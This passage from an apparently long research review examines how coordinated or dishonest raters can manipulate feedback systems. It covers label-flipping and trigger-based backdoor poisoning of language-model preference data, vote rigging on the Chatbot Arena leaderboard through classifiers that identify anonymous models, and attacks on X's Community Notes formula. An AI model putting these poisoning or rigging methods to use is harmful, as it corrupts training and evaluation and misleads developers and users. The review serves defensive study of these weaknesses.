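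| Yang and colleagues | Annotator able to relabel any pair | Labels | 14% (7) or 2.5% (10) | Simplified DPO model | Search for planted flips largely succeeded |
| Nika and colleagues | Supplier of data | Answers and labels | Calculated limits only | Simplified models | Sufficient number grows with the dataset |
| Duan and colleagues | Contributor of images | Images | 2% (about 900) | Two image generators | Target feature in up to 97% of images |

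The attacks that needed the fewest examples gave the manipulator nearly all the labels on some kind of prompt. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, no honest rater had labelled a prompt containing the trigger, so the manipulator controlled every label on triggered prompts with only 0.5% of the dataset. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts counteracted the flipped ones, which is probably why the manipulator needed 25%. When honest and dishonest raters judge the same comparisons, the critical share is the relevant threshold.

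This may also explain why researchers disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Honest labels offset a manipulated one mainly when they cover the same subject, and then the share matters. Adding honest labels on unrelated subjects lowers the manipulator's share without weakening the attack much. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a single dataset, so share and number rose together and the two effects cannot be separated.

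### Why aligned errors do more damage

Suppose the longer answer wins 42% of the comparisons in a dataset. If someone flips 5% of all labels, choosing only pairs that the longer answer lost, its win rate rises to 47%. If careless raters flip a random 5% instead, the longer answer gains 2.9 points from pairs it had lost and loses 2.1 from pairs it had won. Its win rate rises to 42.8%, an increase about a sixth as large as the one from the same number of targeted flips.

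With many features instead of one, the same thing happens in more directions. Yang and colleagues prove that K flips can shift the training gradient by at most:

B√(K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest shift that a single flip can cause, and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely any two of these shifts can line up. The combined effect of 100 flips can be up to 100B if the shifts can line up perfectly, about 33B if μ = 0.1, and 10B if every shift is at right angles to the others. The expression under the square root is the same as the one for the variance of correlated votes, with μ in place of the correlation ρ.

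The experiments support this less directly than they seem to, because all or nearly all of the "random" flips described above favoured the manipulator's goal. Wang and colleagues drew theirs only from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, so every flip still favoured length. These random flips produced longer answers to 57% of prompts, compared with 73% for the chosen flips. They also did more visible harm than the chosen flips, raising the share of harmful answers to 13.7%. Pathmanathan and colleagues picked pairs at random from a dataset labelled for harmlessness, so nearly every flip rewarded the more harmful answer. Both comparisons show how much a manipulator gains by choosing pairs well. Errors that favoured each side equally should have done less to advance the manipulator's goal than either kind of flip.

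One of Fu and colleagues' results fits this explanation. A version of DPO designed to tolerate noisy labels barely reduced the damage.

### Several raters, filters and access

Most of these experiments assume that each item has only one label, as most InstructGPT comparisons did. A developer could instead take the majority of three labels, but whether this protects the model depends on how often honest raters agree. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest and the developer assigns raters at random. If honest raters are always right, the majority label is wrong on only 0.7% of items, compared with 5% for single labels. But if honest raters are right only 70% of the time, two honest raters grouped with a dishonest one will often disagree, and the dishonest rater then decides the result. In that case, dishonest raters lower the majority's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, from 78.4% to 73.9%, but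 lower the accuracy of single labels by only 3.5 points.

Kusaka and colleagues modeled several labels per item, using artificial data, and found that this hardly changed how much manipulation an attack required, measured as the share of labels changed on each item. However, if every item has five labels instead of one, the same share means five times as many flipped labels.

The attacks that rely on choosing the best pairs also require unusual access. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors would each have labelled about 2.5% of the InstructGPT comparisons if they shared the work equally, and none of them could have searched the whole dataset for the most useful 5%. Someone who publishes or maintains a dataset could do that, and could also bypass a majority vote by changing the final result.

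Few of the experiments include the checks a company might run before training. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on their doctored images. Each caught less than 7% of the doctored pairs when set to wrongly discard 1% of clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a method for detecting poisoned images did not separate their poisoned text from the rest.

These detectors examine the content of each example, not who supplied it. Hillel and colleagues trained on their simulated votes without such a filter, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. A company that records which account cast each vote could notice a hundred votes from one account about the same invented animal, but it would have more trouble if those votes came from a hundred accounts.

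## Replayed votes: tests of public chatbot leaderboards

Testing a leaderboard is easier than poisoning a model because it requires no training. Researchers can take an archive of past votes, add or change some of them, recompute the ranking and see which models move. Three groups have done this with votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Each found that a small minority of votes could move some models several places.

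### From votes to ranks

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all its votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that a voter prefers the higher-scoring model. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names.

A model's score depends on how strong its opponents are, so a vote between two other models can change its rank. Suppose models T, A and B have fought 100 battles per pair. T and A won 50 each, A beat B 60 to 40, and T beat B 58 to 42, which puts A just ahead of T. Someone then casts five votes for B over A. Relative to B's score, A's falls about twice as far as T's, and T takes first place.

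### Other uses of the votes

A false ranking misleads people who use it to choose a chatbot, and because the site shares some votes with developers, manipulated votes can also reach training. When LMSYS (2023), the research group that started the site, released a set of conversations, it listed training better models with RLHF among the possible uses. In 2025 LMArena offered developers who wanted to improve their models early access to battles involving those models. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models for the same purpose. Outside researchers have trained on the votes too, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models.

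Arena's *Introducing Max* describes another use of the votes, a router based on more than five million of them that sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. A bloc that raised a model's apparent quality might therefore also cause the router to send that model more prompts.

In 2025, LMArena committed to publishing every vote behind the ranking. The current policy does not include that commitment, and under it Arena releases "a fraction of the data", so outsiders can no longer count on having the full record for a replay.

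### How many votes it takes

A manipulator first has to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this was easy. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or maker more than 90% of the time for every model they report, but the site already discarded votes in which a model named itself. A simple classifier based on word counts worked without that question. With well-chosen prompts, such as mathematics problems or questions in Spanish, it recognised most models more than 95% of the time.

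The researchers then simulated a manipulator who votes for a target model whenever the classifier detects it and otherwise abstains. Moving a top-five model up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, added to about 1.7 million real ones. Models near the bottom, which had fewer votes, were easier to move.

With 129 models paired at random, a given model appears in only about one battle in 65, so the manipulator has to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast a thousand useful votes. The reported vote totals seem to leave out votes cast by mistake. Huang and colleagues assumed that the classifier wrongly detects the target 5% of the time. Over the 206,000 prompts of one attack, that would add at least 10,000 votes for other models, but they report only 3,127 votes in total.

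Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the number of prompts needed by voting in every battle. Their manipulator identifies both models and casts the vote that most improves the target's position relative to the model just above it, even when the target isn't in the battle. Because they count every battle as a vote, their totals are comparable to the number of prompts in Huang and colleagues' study, not the number of votes.

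| Work | Target | Votes | Prompts | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2nd-ranked model | 696 | 45,000 | Up 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5th-ranked model | 3,127 | 206,000 | Up 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 129th-ranked model | 381 | 24,000 | Up 4 |
| Min and colleagues | Six models, 92nd on average | 5,000 | 5,000 | Up 5 on average |
| Min and colleagues | The same six models | 20,000 | 20,000 | Up 10 on average |
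| Min and colleagues | 22 models between 3rd and 64th | 20,000 | 20,000 | Up 2 on average |

Min and colleagues say in their summary that "hundreds" of votes are needed to raise a model's rank, but their detailed results start at 5,000 votes, or about a thousand per place gained. A few hundred may be enough when two models are nearly tied. Higher up the ranking, 20,000 votes gained only about two places.

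Most of these results assume that the manipulator always knows which models are in the battle. When the models in half the battles could not be identified, 20,000 votes raised the target four to six places instead of about ten. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a battle. Adding 100,000 honest votes made little difference, perhaps because the archive already held 1.7 million. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the manipulator had to identify them with a classifier that was right about 80% of the time, and four target models rose by an average of three to five places. However, that test used an archive of only about 23,000 votes, which is easier to shift.

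*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) also used a small archive, with 55,000 votes on 64 models. It treated the archive's ranking as correct and tracked three models. With 10% hostile votes, these rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. The last change is eleven places, but the paper labels it as nine, so one of its figures is wrong. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so each had few honest votes to offset the hostile ones.

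### From the archive to the live site

A replay measures how sensitive the ranking formula is to extra votes, but not whether a manipulator would get those votes past the site's defences, because votes added to an archive don't go through bot checks or daily limits. Replays also aren't evidence that anyone has tried. When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Replays treat the archived votes as honest, so any earlier manipulation would be part of the ranking they start from.

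In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran one small test on the live site, using a program to submit 100 prompts and vote "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. The program got past the bot checks. This shows that the site accepted automated votes, but it could still have filtered them out later. A hundred ties are also much less conspicuous than thousands of votes for one model.

In the test, a fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model its developer released two days later. The site was apparently showing it more often than random pairing would, to collect votes quickly. Someone promoting a new model might therefore need only a few prompts per useful vote instead of 65.

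New models are also vulnerable because Arena may list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. If a bloc casts 100 of those votes for the model and honest voters prefer it half the time, its win rate rises from 50% to 55%, which adds about 35 points to its score. For comparison, two versions of Arena's own router, one of which ranked first overall, were five points apart.

### The safeguards

When Huang and colleagues began working with the site's operators, the site already had bot protection, limits on each visitor's voting, and a check for users with unusual voting patterns. The operators then began adding logins and a further bot test. The aim was to make manipulation expensive, because Huang and colleagues thought it almost impossible to stop someone who could pay many people to vote.

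They estimated that an attack on a site without defences would cost about $440, mostly for training the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the manipulator would have to prepare a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, and moving the second-ranked model to first would cost about $99,000. If the site also limited each account to 50 prompts, the manipulator would need 900 accounts. But a model's own developer, who has the most to gain, can avoid much of this expense by hiding a statistical watermark in the model's answers, or by keeping a copy of everything the model writes and looking for a match.

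Looking for unusual voters worked only against clumsy manipulators. In battles without the target model, Huang and colleagues' check caught manipulators who voted randomly but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking would expose those who followed it, because they would copy its errors, but it would also mislead everyone else. Min and colleagues found that their manipulator could escape most detection by casting about 20% normal votes, which reduced its gain in rank by less than 15%.

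They also tried discarding any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, but the target models still rose by six or seven places. Such a filter would be risky even if it worked better. If 75% of people prefer A to B, it discards the votes of the other 25%, who may be sincere, and makes the existing ranking harder to correct.

Arena has since changed how it filters votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it tightened its limit on votes from frequently repeated prompts, which now removes about 10% of all votes, and began using a language model to find prompts that ask a model to identify itself. In September 2025 it started removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. An overhaul in January 2026 applied the filters more consistently and changed the rankings only slightly. The small change could mean there were few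 bad votes or that the filters missed them.

The site's rules have become stricter too. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids bad-faith votes, payment for votes, automated access and multiple accounts. Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to try again. Someone manipulating that ranking would have to imitate a whole working session.

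The three replays predate most of these changes, so their figures describe the site as it was in 2024 and early 2025. A manipulator who relied on a few prompts would probably do worse today. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so a filter for repeated prompts would not stop it.

Arena has had more success correcting unintended errors that voters share. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and to favour models from the same company as the model that had been answering before. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate and remove its effect on the scores. It could do this because its records show the position of each answer and the company behind each model, though not which voters have agreed to vote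 together.

### Careless votes and coordinated votes

Zhao and colleagues also replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, to imitate visitors who click without reading. One of the three models rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. A developer who saw only the new ranking could not tell whether a five-place rise came from careless voting or a coordinated campaign.

The difference between careless and coordinated voting appears only as votes accumulate. Suppose 55% of honest voters prefer model A to model B, and the other 10% of the pool either choose at random or always vote for B. In both cases, B could easily be ahead after 100 votes. After 10,000 votes, A is almost certain to lead if the 10% choose at random, but B leads about 85% of the time if they always vote for B. More votes therefore help against a bloc only if the bloc cannot grow along with the pool.

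Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make careless voters think or abstain. They also suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree about which models are better. Neither measure would help much against a competent bloc, whose members can write plausible reasons and vote honestly whenever the model they are targeting is not in the comparison. Detecting such a bloc requires evidence that links its accounts, such as many new accounts that all favour the same model. Logins and voting limits help by making each extra account take more work.

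Removing individual votes that disagree with the majority would be a poor remedy for either problem. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students mostly agreed about as often as chance would produce, and their highest agreement score was 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Such a filter would have discarded many of their votes. A manipulator could also hide among honest voters by asking only questions on which they disagree.

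## Community Notes: the cross-camp agreement rule and simulated attacks on it

Arena gives every accepted vote the same weight and depends on filters to keep out coordinated blocs. Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature, has a pooling rule meant to give a one-sided bloc little influence even if all its ratings are accepted. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test whether the rule works. The data released in January 2025 contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

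X adopted this rule in March 2022 to replace a simple majority vote, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Under a majority vote, whichever side sent more raters could decide whether a note appeared. Few notes now get the required support from both sides. In the January 2025 data, 7.9% of notes had the status "helpful", which makes a note visible to everyone, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Meta has adopted X's algorithm for its own version, and Meta's *Community Notes* likewise lists past ratings as one sign of whether contributors have different views.

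### How a note gets its score

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's model approximates each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

The constant μ is the same for every rating. The rater intercept measures generosity, so it is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The model infers each rater's and each note's position, a number mostly between −1 and 1, from the ratings alone. These positions usually correspond to political orientation. If a rater's and a note's positions have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the note's score, the part of its ratings that neither generosity nor political agreement explains. X displays a note only if its score is at least about 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes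 several further checks (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

X refits the model every hour by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large intercepts and positions. The penalty is five times heavier for intercepts, which include a note's score, than for positions (0.15 against 0.03), so when a note's score and its position could explain the same ratings, the fit relies mostly on the position. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on a note's score has the same effect as about nine extra ratings pulling it towards zero. Even a note that both sides unanimously call helpful therefore needs about 14 ratings to reach 0.40.

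If each rater's position and generosity are held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line through points on a graph. Each point is one rating, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus μ and the rater's generosity, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's position. Its height at zero is the note's score, which estimates how someone exactly in the middle would rate the note.

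Suppose a bloc of 40 people, all at position 0.5, call a note helpful. With μ and each rater's intercept at 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use, every one of these ratings becomes a point at a height of 0.66. The line has to pass close to that height at 0.5, but no rating shows how high it should be in the middle. Because a steep slope costs less than a high score, the fit gives the note a position of 0.67 and a score of only 0.27. Adding raters on the same side hardly helps, whereas a few from the other side do:

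| Helpful ratings at position 0.5 | Helpful ratings at position −0.5 | Note's position | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

A majority vote would approve the note in all four cases. Under X's formula, the note fails with 10,000 supporters on one side but passes with 43 across two sides, although X separately requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

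The position term absorbs less of a bloc's support when its members are near the middle. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model places raters with little history there, because it has no evidence that they lean either way. The term would also absorb little support from a bloc whose common interest isn't political. If a company's customers are spread evenly across both sides and all reject a note criticising it, their ratings look like cross-party agreement. X could give the model more dimensions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might then reward agreement across differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note.

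### Manufactured disagreement

A rater's position depends entirely on how that account has rated other notes, so one person could control several accounts that appear to be political opponents and have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested this only in simulation, not on the live system. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI. In one test, 100 simulated accounts ended up with positions from about −0.4 to 0.4.

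The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old, since X locks a note's status after that. They estimated how many extra ratings each note would need to lift its score above 0.40. To do this, they repeatedly added whichever single rating raised the score most. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

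| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's main figure is that up to 10.7% of notes below the median could be moved this way, assuming accounts can be anywhere in the range that real raters occupy. The simulated accounts reached only a narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. Most of the movable notes were already fairly close to the threshold. A low score does not mean that a note is false, since a good note with few ratings also scores low. The percentages therefore measure how easily scores move, and are weak evidence of how many false notes a manipulator could get displayed.

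Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If a rater at position 1 joins the same 40 supporters at position 0.5 and calls the note not helpful, the line has to drop towards the right, so it tilts and its height in the middle rises. The score goes from 0.27 to 0.32, while a "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.28. A "not helpful" rating can have this effect only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new one is further out on that side. Laprevotte describes the reverse case, in which a supporting rating lowers the score of a note near the threshold. If the model already predicts that a rater will like the note, a "helpful" rating may add less than 0.40 after adjustment and pull the average down.

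The calculation assumes that nobody else reacts, but on X, once a note becomes visible, it attracts more ratings, which may remove it again. Other simplifications may make the attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating one at a time may miss a smaller combination that would also work, and the researchers gave every account average generosity, although other values could have had more effect. Most importantly, they studied only the formula, without the checks that X applies around it.

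### The checks around the formula

Selvam and colleagues estimated that lifting one suitable note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts. X responded by adding a check based on ratings it requests. Contributors usually rate notes they come across or look for, but X also asks some of them, through notifications and a special feed, to rate particular notes. The check recomputes a note's score from these requested ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note as helpful.

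A manipulator can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X asks about, so X's requests are a limited form of random assignment. If X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the manipulator would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, raising the estimated cost to about $3,000.

The sample also has to be large enough to give a usable score. Laprevotte judged notes that a proposed rule would publish by using ratings that X marks as coming from its own sampling. In one comparison, only 635 of 11,498 of these notes had at least three such ratings. However, X had not displayed those notes, and it may collect more ratings for notes that are close to being displayed.

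X also looks for correlated raters, accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. It can discard their ratings, or recompute scores without them and see which notes change most. This works best against a manipulator who uses the same accounts on many notes, because each additional note provides more evidence of coordination. A group that acts together only once leaves much less evidence.

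Another check recomputes scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is considerably more polarised than contributors in general, which is a reason for this check even without manipulation. Requiring four helpful ratings from each side adds little protection against accounts that imitate opponents, because they satisfy the requirement automatically.

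### Voting good notes down

The check on solicited ratings, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only stop a note from appearing. It does not restore a good note that hostile raters have pushed below 0.40, and the formula makes this easier than promoting a bad one. Consider a large pool of raters of average generosity, evenly divided between the two sides. A helpful rating counts as 0.66 after adjustment and an unhelpful one as −0.34, so the average reaches 0.40 only if 74% of ratings are helpful. Suppose honest raters call a note helpful with probability p, and a bloc that is itself spread across both sides always rejects it. The note stays up only if the bloc's share b satisfies:

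b < 1 − 0.74/p

This is the critical share again, with 0.74 in place of one half. To block a note, a bloc needs 18% of the ratings if nine out of ten honest raters call the note helpful and 7.5% if eight out of ten do, compared with 44% and 37.5% under a majority vote. Promoting a note is correspondingly harder. A bloc would need 35% of the ratings to push through a note that 60% of honest raters call helpful, which would pass a majority vote without any help.

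Laprevotte found the same imbalance when he added coordinated ratings from accounts with established rating histories to real notes and rescored them with his own version of X's main formula. His sample had 10,000 undisplayed notes and 10,000 displayed ones.

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Undisplayed notes promoted | Displayed notes taken down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
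| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

One account could remove so many notes because displayed notes tend to score just above the threshold, with a median of 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction. That reconstruction is approximate, and passes about 60% of the notes that X's main formula published. It also lacks some of the live system's protection. For example, according to Selvam and colleagues, some displayed notes lose their status only when their score falls below 0.39.

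Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression by simulating 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and political slant, then ran X's public code on the resulting 1.8 million ratings. Because they knew these true values, which are unknown for real notes, they could count the code's mistakes.

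The code made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it left out only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When notes had as few ratings as they do on X, it left out roughly 40%. The share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in how generously they rated.

Truong and colleagues then made some raters dishonest. Once about 12% of raters were rejecting every note that deserved to be displayed, the system displayed only unhelpful notes. Dishonest raters who rejected only good notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and notes with the other slant were unaffected. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they chose notes from their own side.

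X's code includes a filter that removes raters whose judgments match the final results less than two-thirds of the time. Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to this filter, which no longer removes dishonest raters once there are enough of them to change the results, but the outcome was much the same when they switched the filter off, so its failure cannot be the main cause. The collapse may instead occur because a note needs far more than half of its ratings to be favourable, so a small hostile share can block it.

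Blocs that openly belong to one side can also damage the scores of the other side's notes. Goyal and colleagues used real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election and formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters, each drawn from one side. They had each group reject well-scored notes from the other side that already had at least 200 ratings. The scores typically moved by about 0.3 standard deviations with groups of ten and 0.6 with groups of 80. But Goyal and colleagues penalised positions and intercepts equally, so their model attributes less one-sided voting to positions than X's does. They also measured only changes in score, and didn't test whether notes would disappear.

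### Fewer than ten ratings or a fifth of all raters

"Fewer than ten ratings" and "5–20% of raters" describe similar amounts of manipulation per note. Truong and colleagues distributed their dishonest raters over all the notes at random, and each note had 92 ratings on average, so 5% to 20% comes to about five to 18 hostile ratings per note. This is close to the numbers in Laprevotte's replay and in Selvam and colleagues' calculation. X's data for June 2025 contain about 1.15 million raters, of whom 5% would be some 58,000 people, but a bloc that concentrated on a few notes would need a far smaller share.

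The two studies also give their manipulators different advantages. Selvam and colleagues' manipulator promotes a single note using accounts at well-chosen positions, and has to predict how the model will score notes. Truong and colleagues' dishonest raters have no special positions, but they know exactly which notes deserve to be displayed. Real partisans have to guess which notes those are, and would sometimes reject notes that were going to fail anyway. But suppression takes no technical skill. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* reports that Telegram channels have urged their subscribers to rate particular notes as unhelpful.

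Selvam and colleagues start from real ratings, which include real people's biases, but they cannot tell which notes are good. Truong and colleagues know which notes are good because they simulate honest raters who behave as X's model assumes, with a single political dimension. They present this as the most basic test the code should pass, so its errors suggest it would also make errors with real raters, who are more complicated. Neither study includes most of X's checks for coordinated accounts, so their figures describe weaknesses in the formula and probably overstate how easily someone could manipulate X today.

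### Errors that both camps share

The position term removes support that follows the divide between the two sides, so it does not correct a mistake that both sides make. Suppose a false note cites a forged document that looks genuine to everyone, and 20 raters at each position call the note helpful. The note scores 0.54, the same as a true note with the same ratings.

The formula still gives some protection, because a forgery would have to persuade about 74% of a large, balanced pool instead of half. But that protection comes from the high threshold, so a plain vote with a 74% threshold would provide it too. The threshold also does harm when the shared mistake is to reject something true. If a misleading article convinces 30% of raters on both sides that a correct note is wrong, the note stays hidden even though all the others support it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across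 languages, observes that bridging does not address bias by omission. An accurate correction may likewise never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

Solicited ratings correct for who chooses to rate a note, but they would not expose a mistake that contributors share, because the people X asks are likely to believe the same forgery. The simulations do not test this kind of error either. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, honest raters respond to a note's true helpfulness and make independent random errors, so nothing misleads all of them at once.

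Giving more weight to raters with a good record could make shared errors worse. Goyal and colleagues propose a version of the formula that gives a rater more influence if their past ratings, once adjusted for politics, match the scores that notes eventually received. In their test with coordinated groups, the targeted scores moved 8% to 39% less under this version. But if most raters share a mistake that affects many notes, the few who avoid it will match the scores less well and lose influence. Goyal and colleagues also measured how quickly each formula's early scores approached its own later ones. They acknowledge that this test would not detect a formula that settles quickly on consistently wrong scores.

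Only evidence from outside the pool can show how often both sides are wrong together. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, which suggests that shared errors rarely got through on that subject. Raters could check those notes against published medical evidence, but they have no such check for a breaking story when every available report repeats the same false claim.

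## Observed cases in systems in use

Simulated attacks show only what a bloc of raters could do to a rating system, so researchers looking for actual manipulation have to examine real votes. Those votes seldom show why people voted as they did. Raters who vote alike may have coordinated, or they may support the same party or believe the same report.

### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

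The news site Indicator describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. Five accounts tried to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by others tied to the Conservative Party. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. It is unclear who ran the five accounts.

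It is a reasonable inference that the accounts coordinated. The votes alone are weak evidence, because five loyal Conservatives who had never met might also reject nearly every note criticising their leader. The identical wording is stronger evidence, although contributors can read one another's notes, so one account could have copied another without any agreement. That is less likely when the accounts also vote alike and two of them appear mainly for one campaign.

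The effect of the group's votes is also an inference. An unusually high share of the notes it targeted lost their "helpful" status and disappeared from view. Five accounts could plausibly achieve this, since five or fewer were enough to take down two-thirds of displayed notes in Laprevotte's replay. But other people were rating the same notes, and some of them presumably also wanted to protect the party. Indicator adds that the group sometimes failed and that some of its objections were correct.

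### Displayed notes that disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, measured how often notes disappear in general. Of 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and mid-2024, X displayed 43,782 and later withdrew 30.2% of those. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or if its author was verified or had many followers. A note on a prime minister's post was therefore more likely to disappear even without a campaign against it, although notes disappeared somewhat less often from posts by right-leaning authors than from posts by left-leaning ones.

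The researchers then compared ratings in the four hours before and after X first displayed each note. The number of new ratings immediately rose by 39% on average, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. To see who was responding, they sorted raters by how often they had agreed with the note's author in the past. For notes that later disappeared, the balance of helpful over unhelpful ratings changed as follows:

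| Raters | Change in net helpful ratings per note, per quarter of an hour |
|---|---|
| Usually agree with the note's author | +0.30 |
| In between | +0.29 |
| Usually disagree with the note's author | −0.08 |

Every three hours, the opponents added roughly one net vote against each note, while everyone else added about seven in favour. These votes would have made the notes safer under a majority vote, but under X's formula a few opposing votes can outweigh a larger number of supporting ones.

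When Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the opponents' ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of ideological or strategic voting, and less because of poor quality. The recalculation supports this less than it seems to, because leaving out the people most likely to vote no will raise a score whether or not those people are right. Chance probably contributes too, since some notes pass X's threshold on a lucky run of early ratings and fall back when more typical ones arrive.

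The data show that raters split along familiar lines once a note is visible, but Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish coordination from individual bias or ordinary partisan disagreement.

A handful of people can also affect many notes without acting together. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* reran X's code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed. The analysis gives no evidence that the ten coordinated. Because many displayed notes score just above the threshold, removing the same number of ratings at random might also have hidden some of them.

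### Elections

A rule that requires agreement between opponents will display few notes on subjects that divide them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, tested this on 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They first checked whether the positions that X's formula infers from ratings correspond to real political divisions, estimating the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament each user followed. Given two notes on opposite sides of X's scale, they could tell which note was on which side from the politics of the users whose posts received the notes about 81% of the time, averaged across the countries. The formula was designed and tested in the United States, but it evidently finds the main political divide elsewhere too.

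Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, which few people defend, the figure was 39%. X rarely displayed notes on posts from prominent accounts on both political sides in the United States. Among posts with a proposed note, it displayed one on 3% of Elon Musk's and on fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

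Honest disagreement between the two sides could explain these gaps without any manipulation, because it has the same effect under X's rule. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the hidden election notes deserved to appear, since some may have been opinions presented as corrections.

During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a plainly false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) traces the rumour to a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating its counts. Musk and several right-wing influencers spread the accusation of fraud that followed. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, people wrote fifty Community Notes correcting the rumour, but X displayed none of them because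 raters could not agree.

This looks like shared persuasion. The rumour and its reach are well documented, but its effect on the raters is inferred. Some may have believed the rumour, while others may have rejected the notes out of loyalty.

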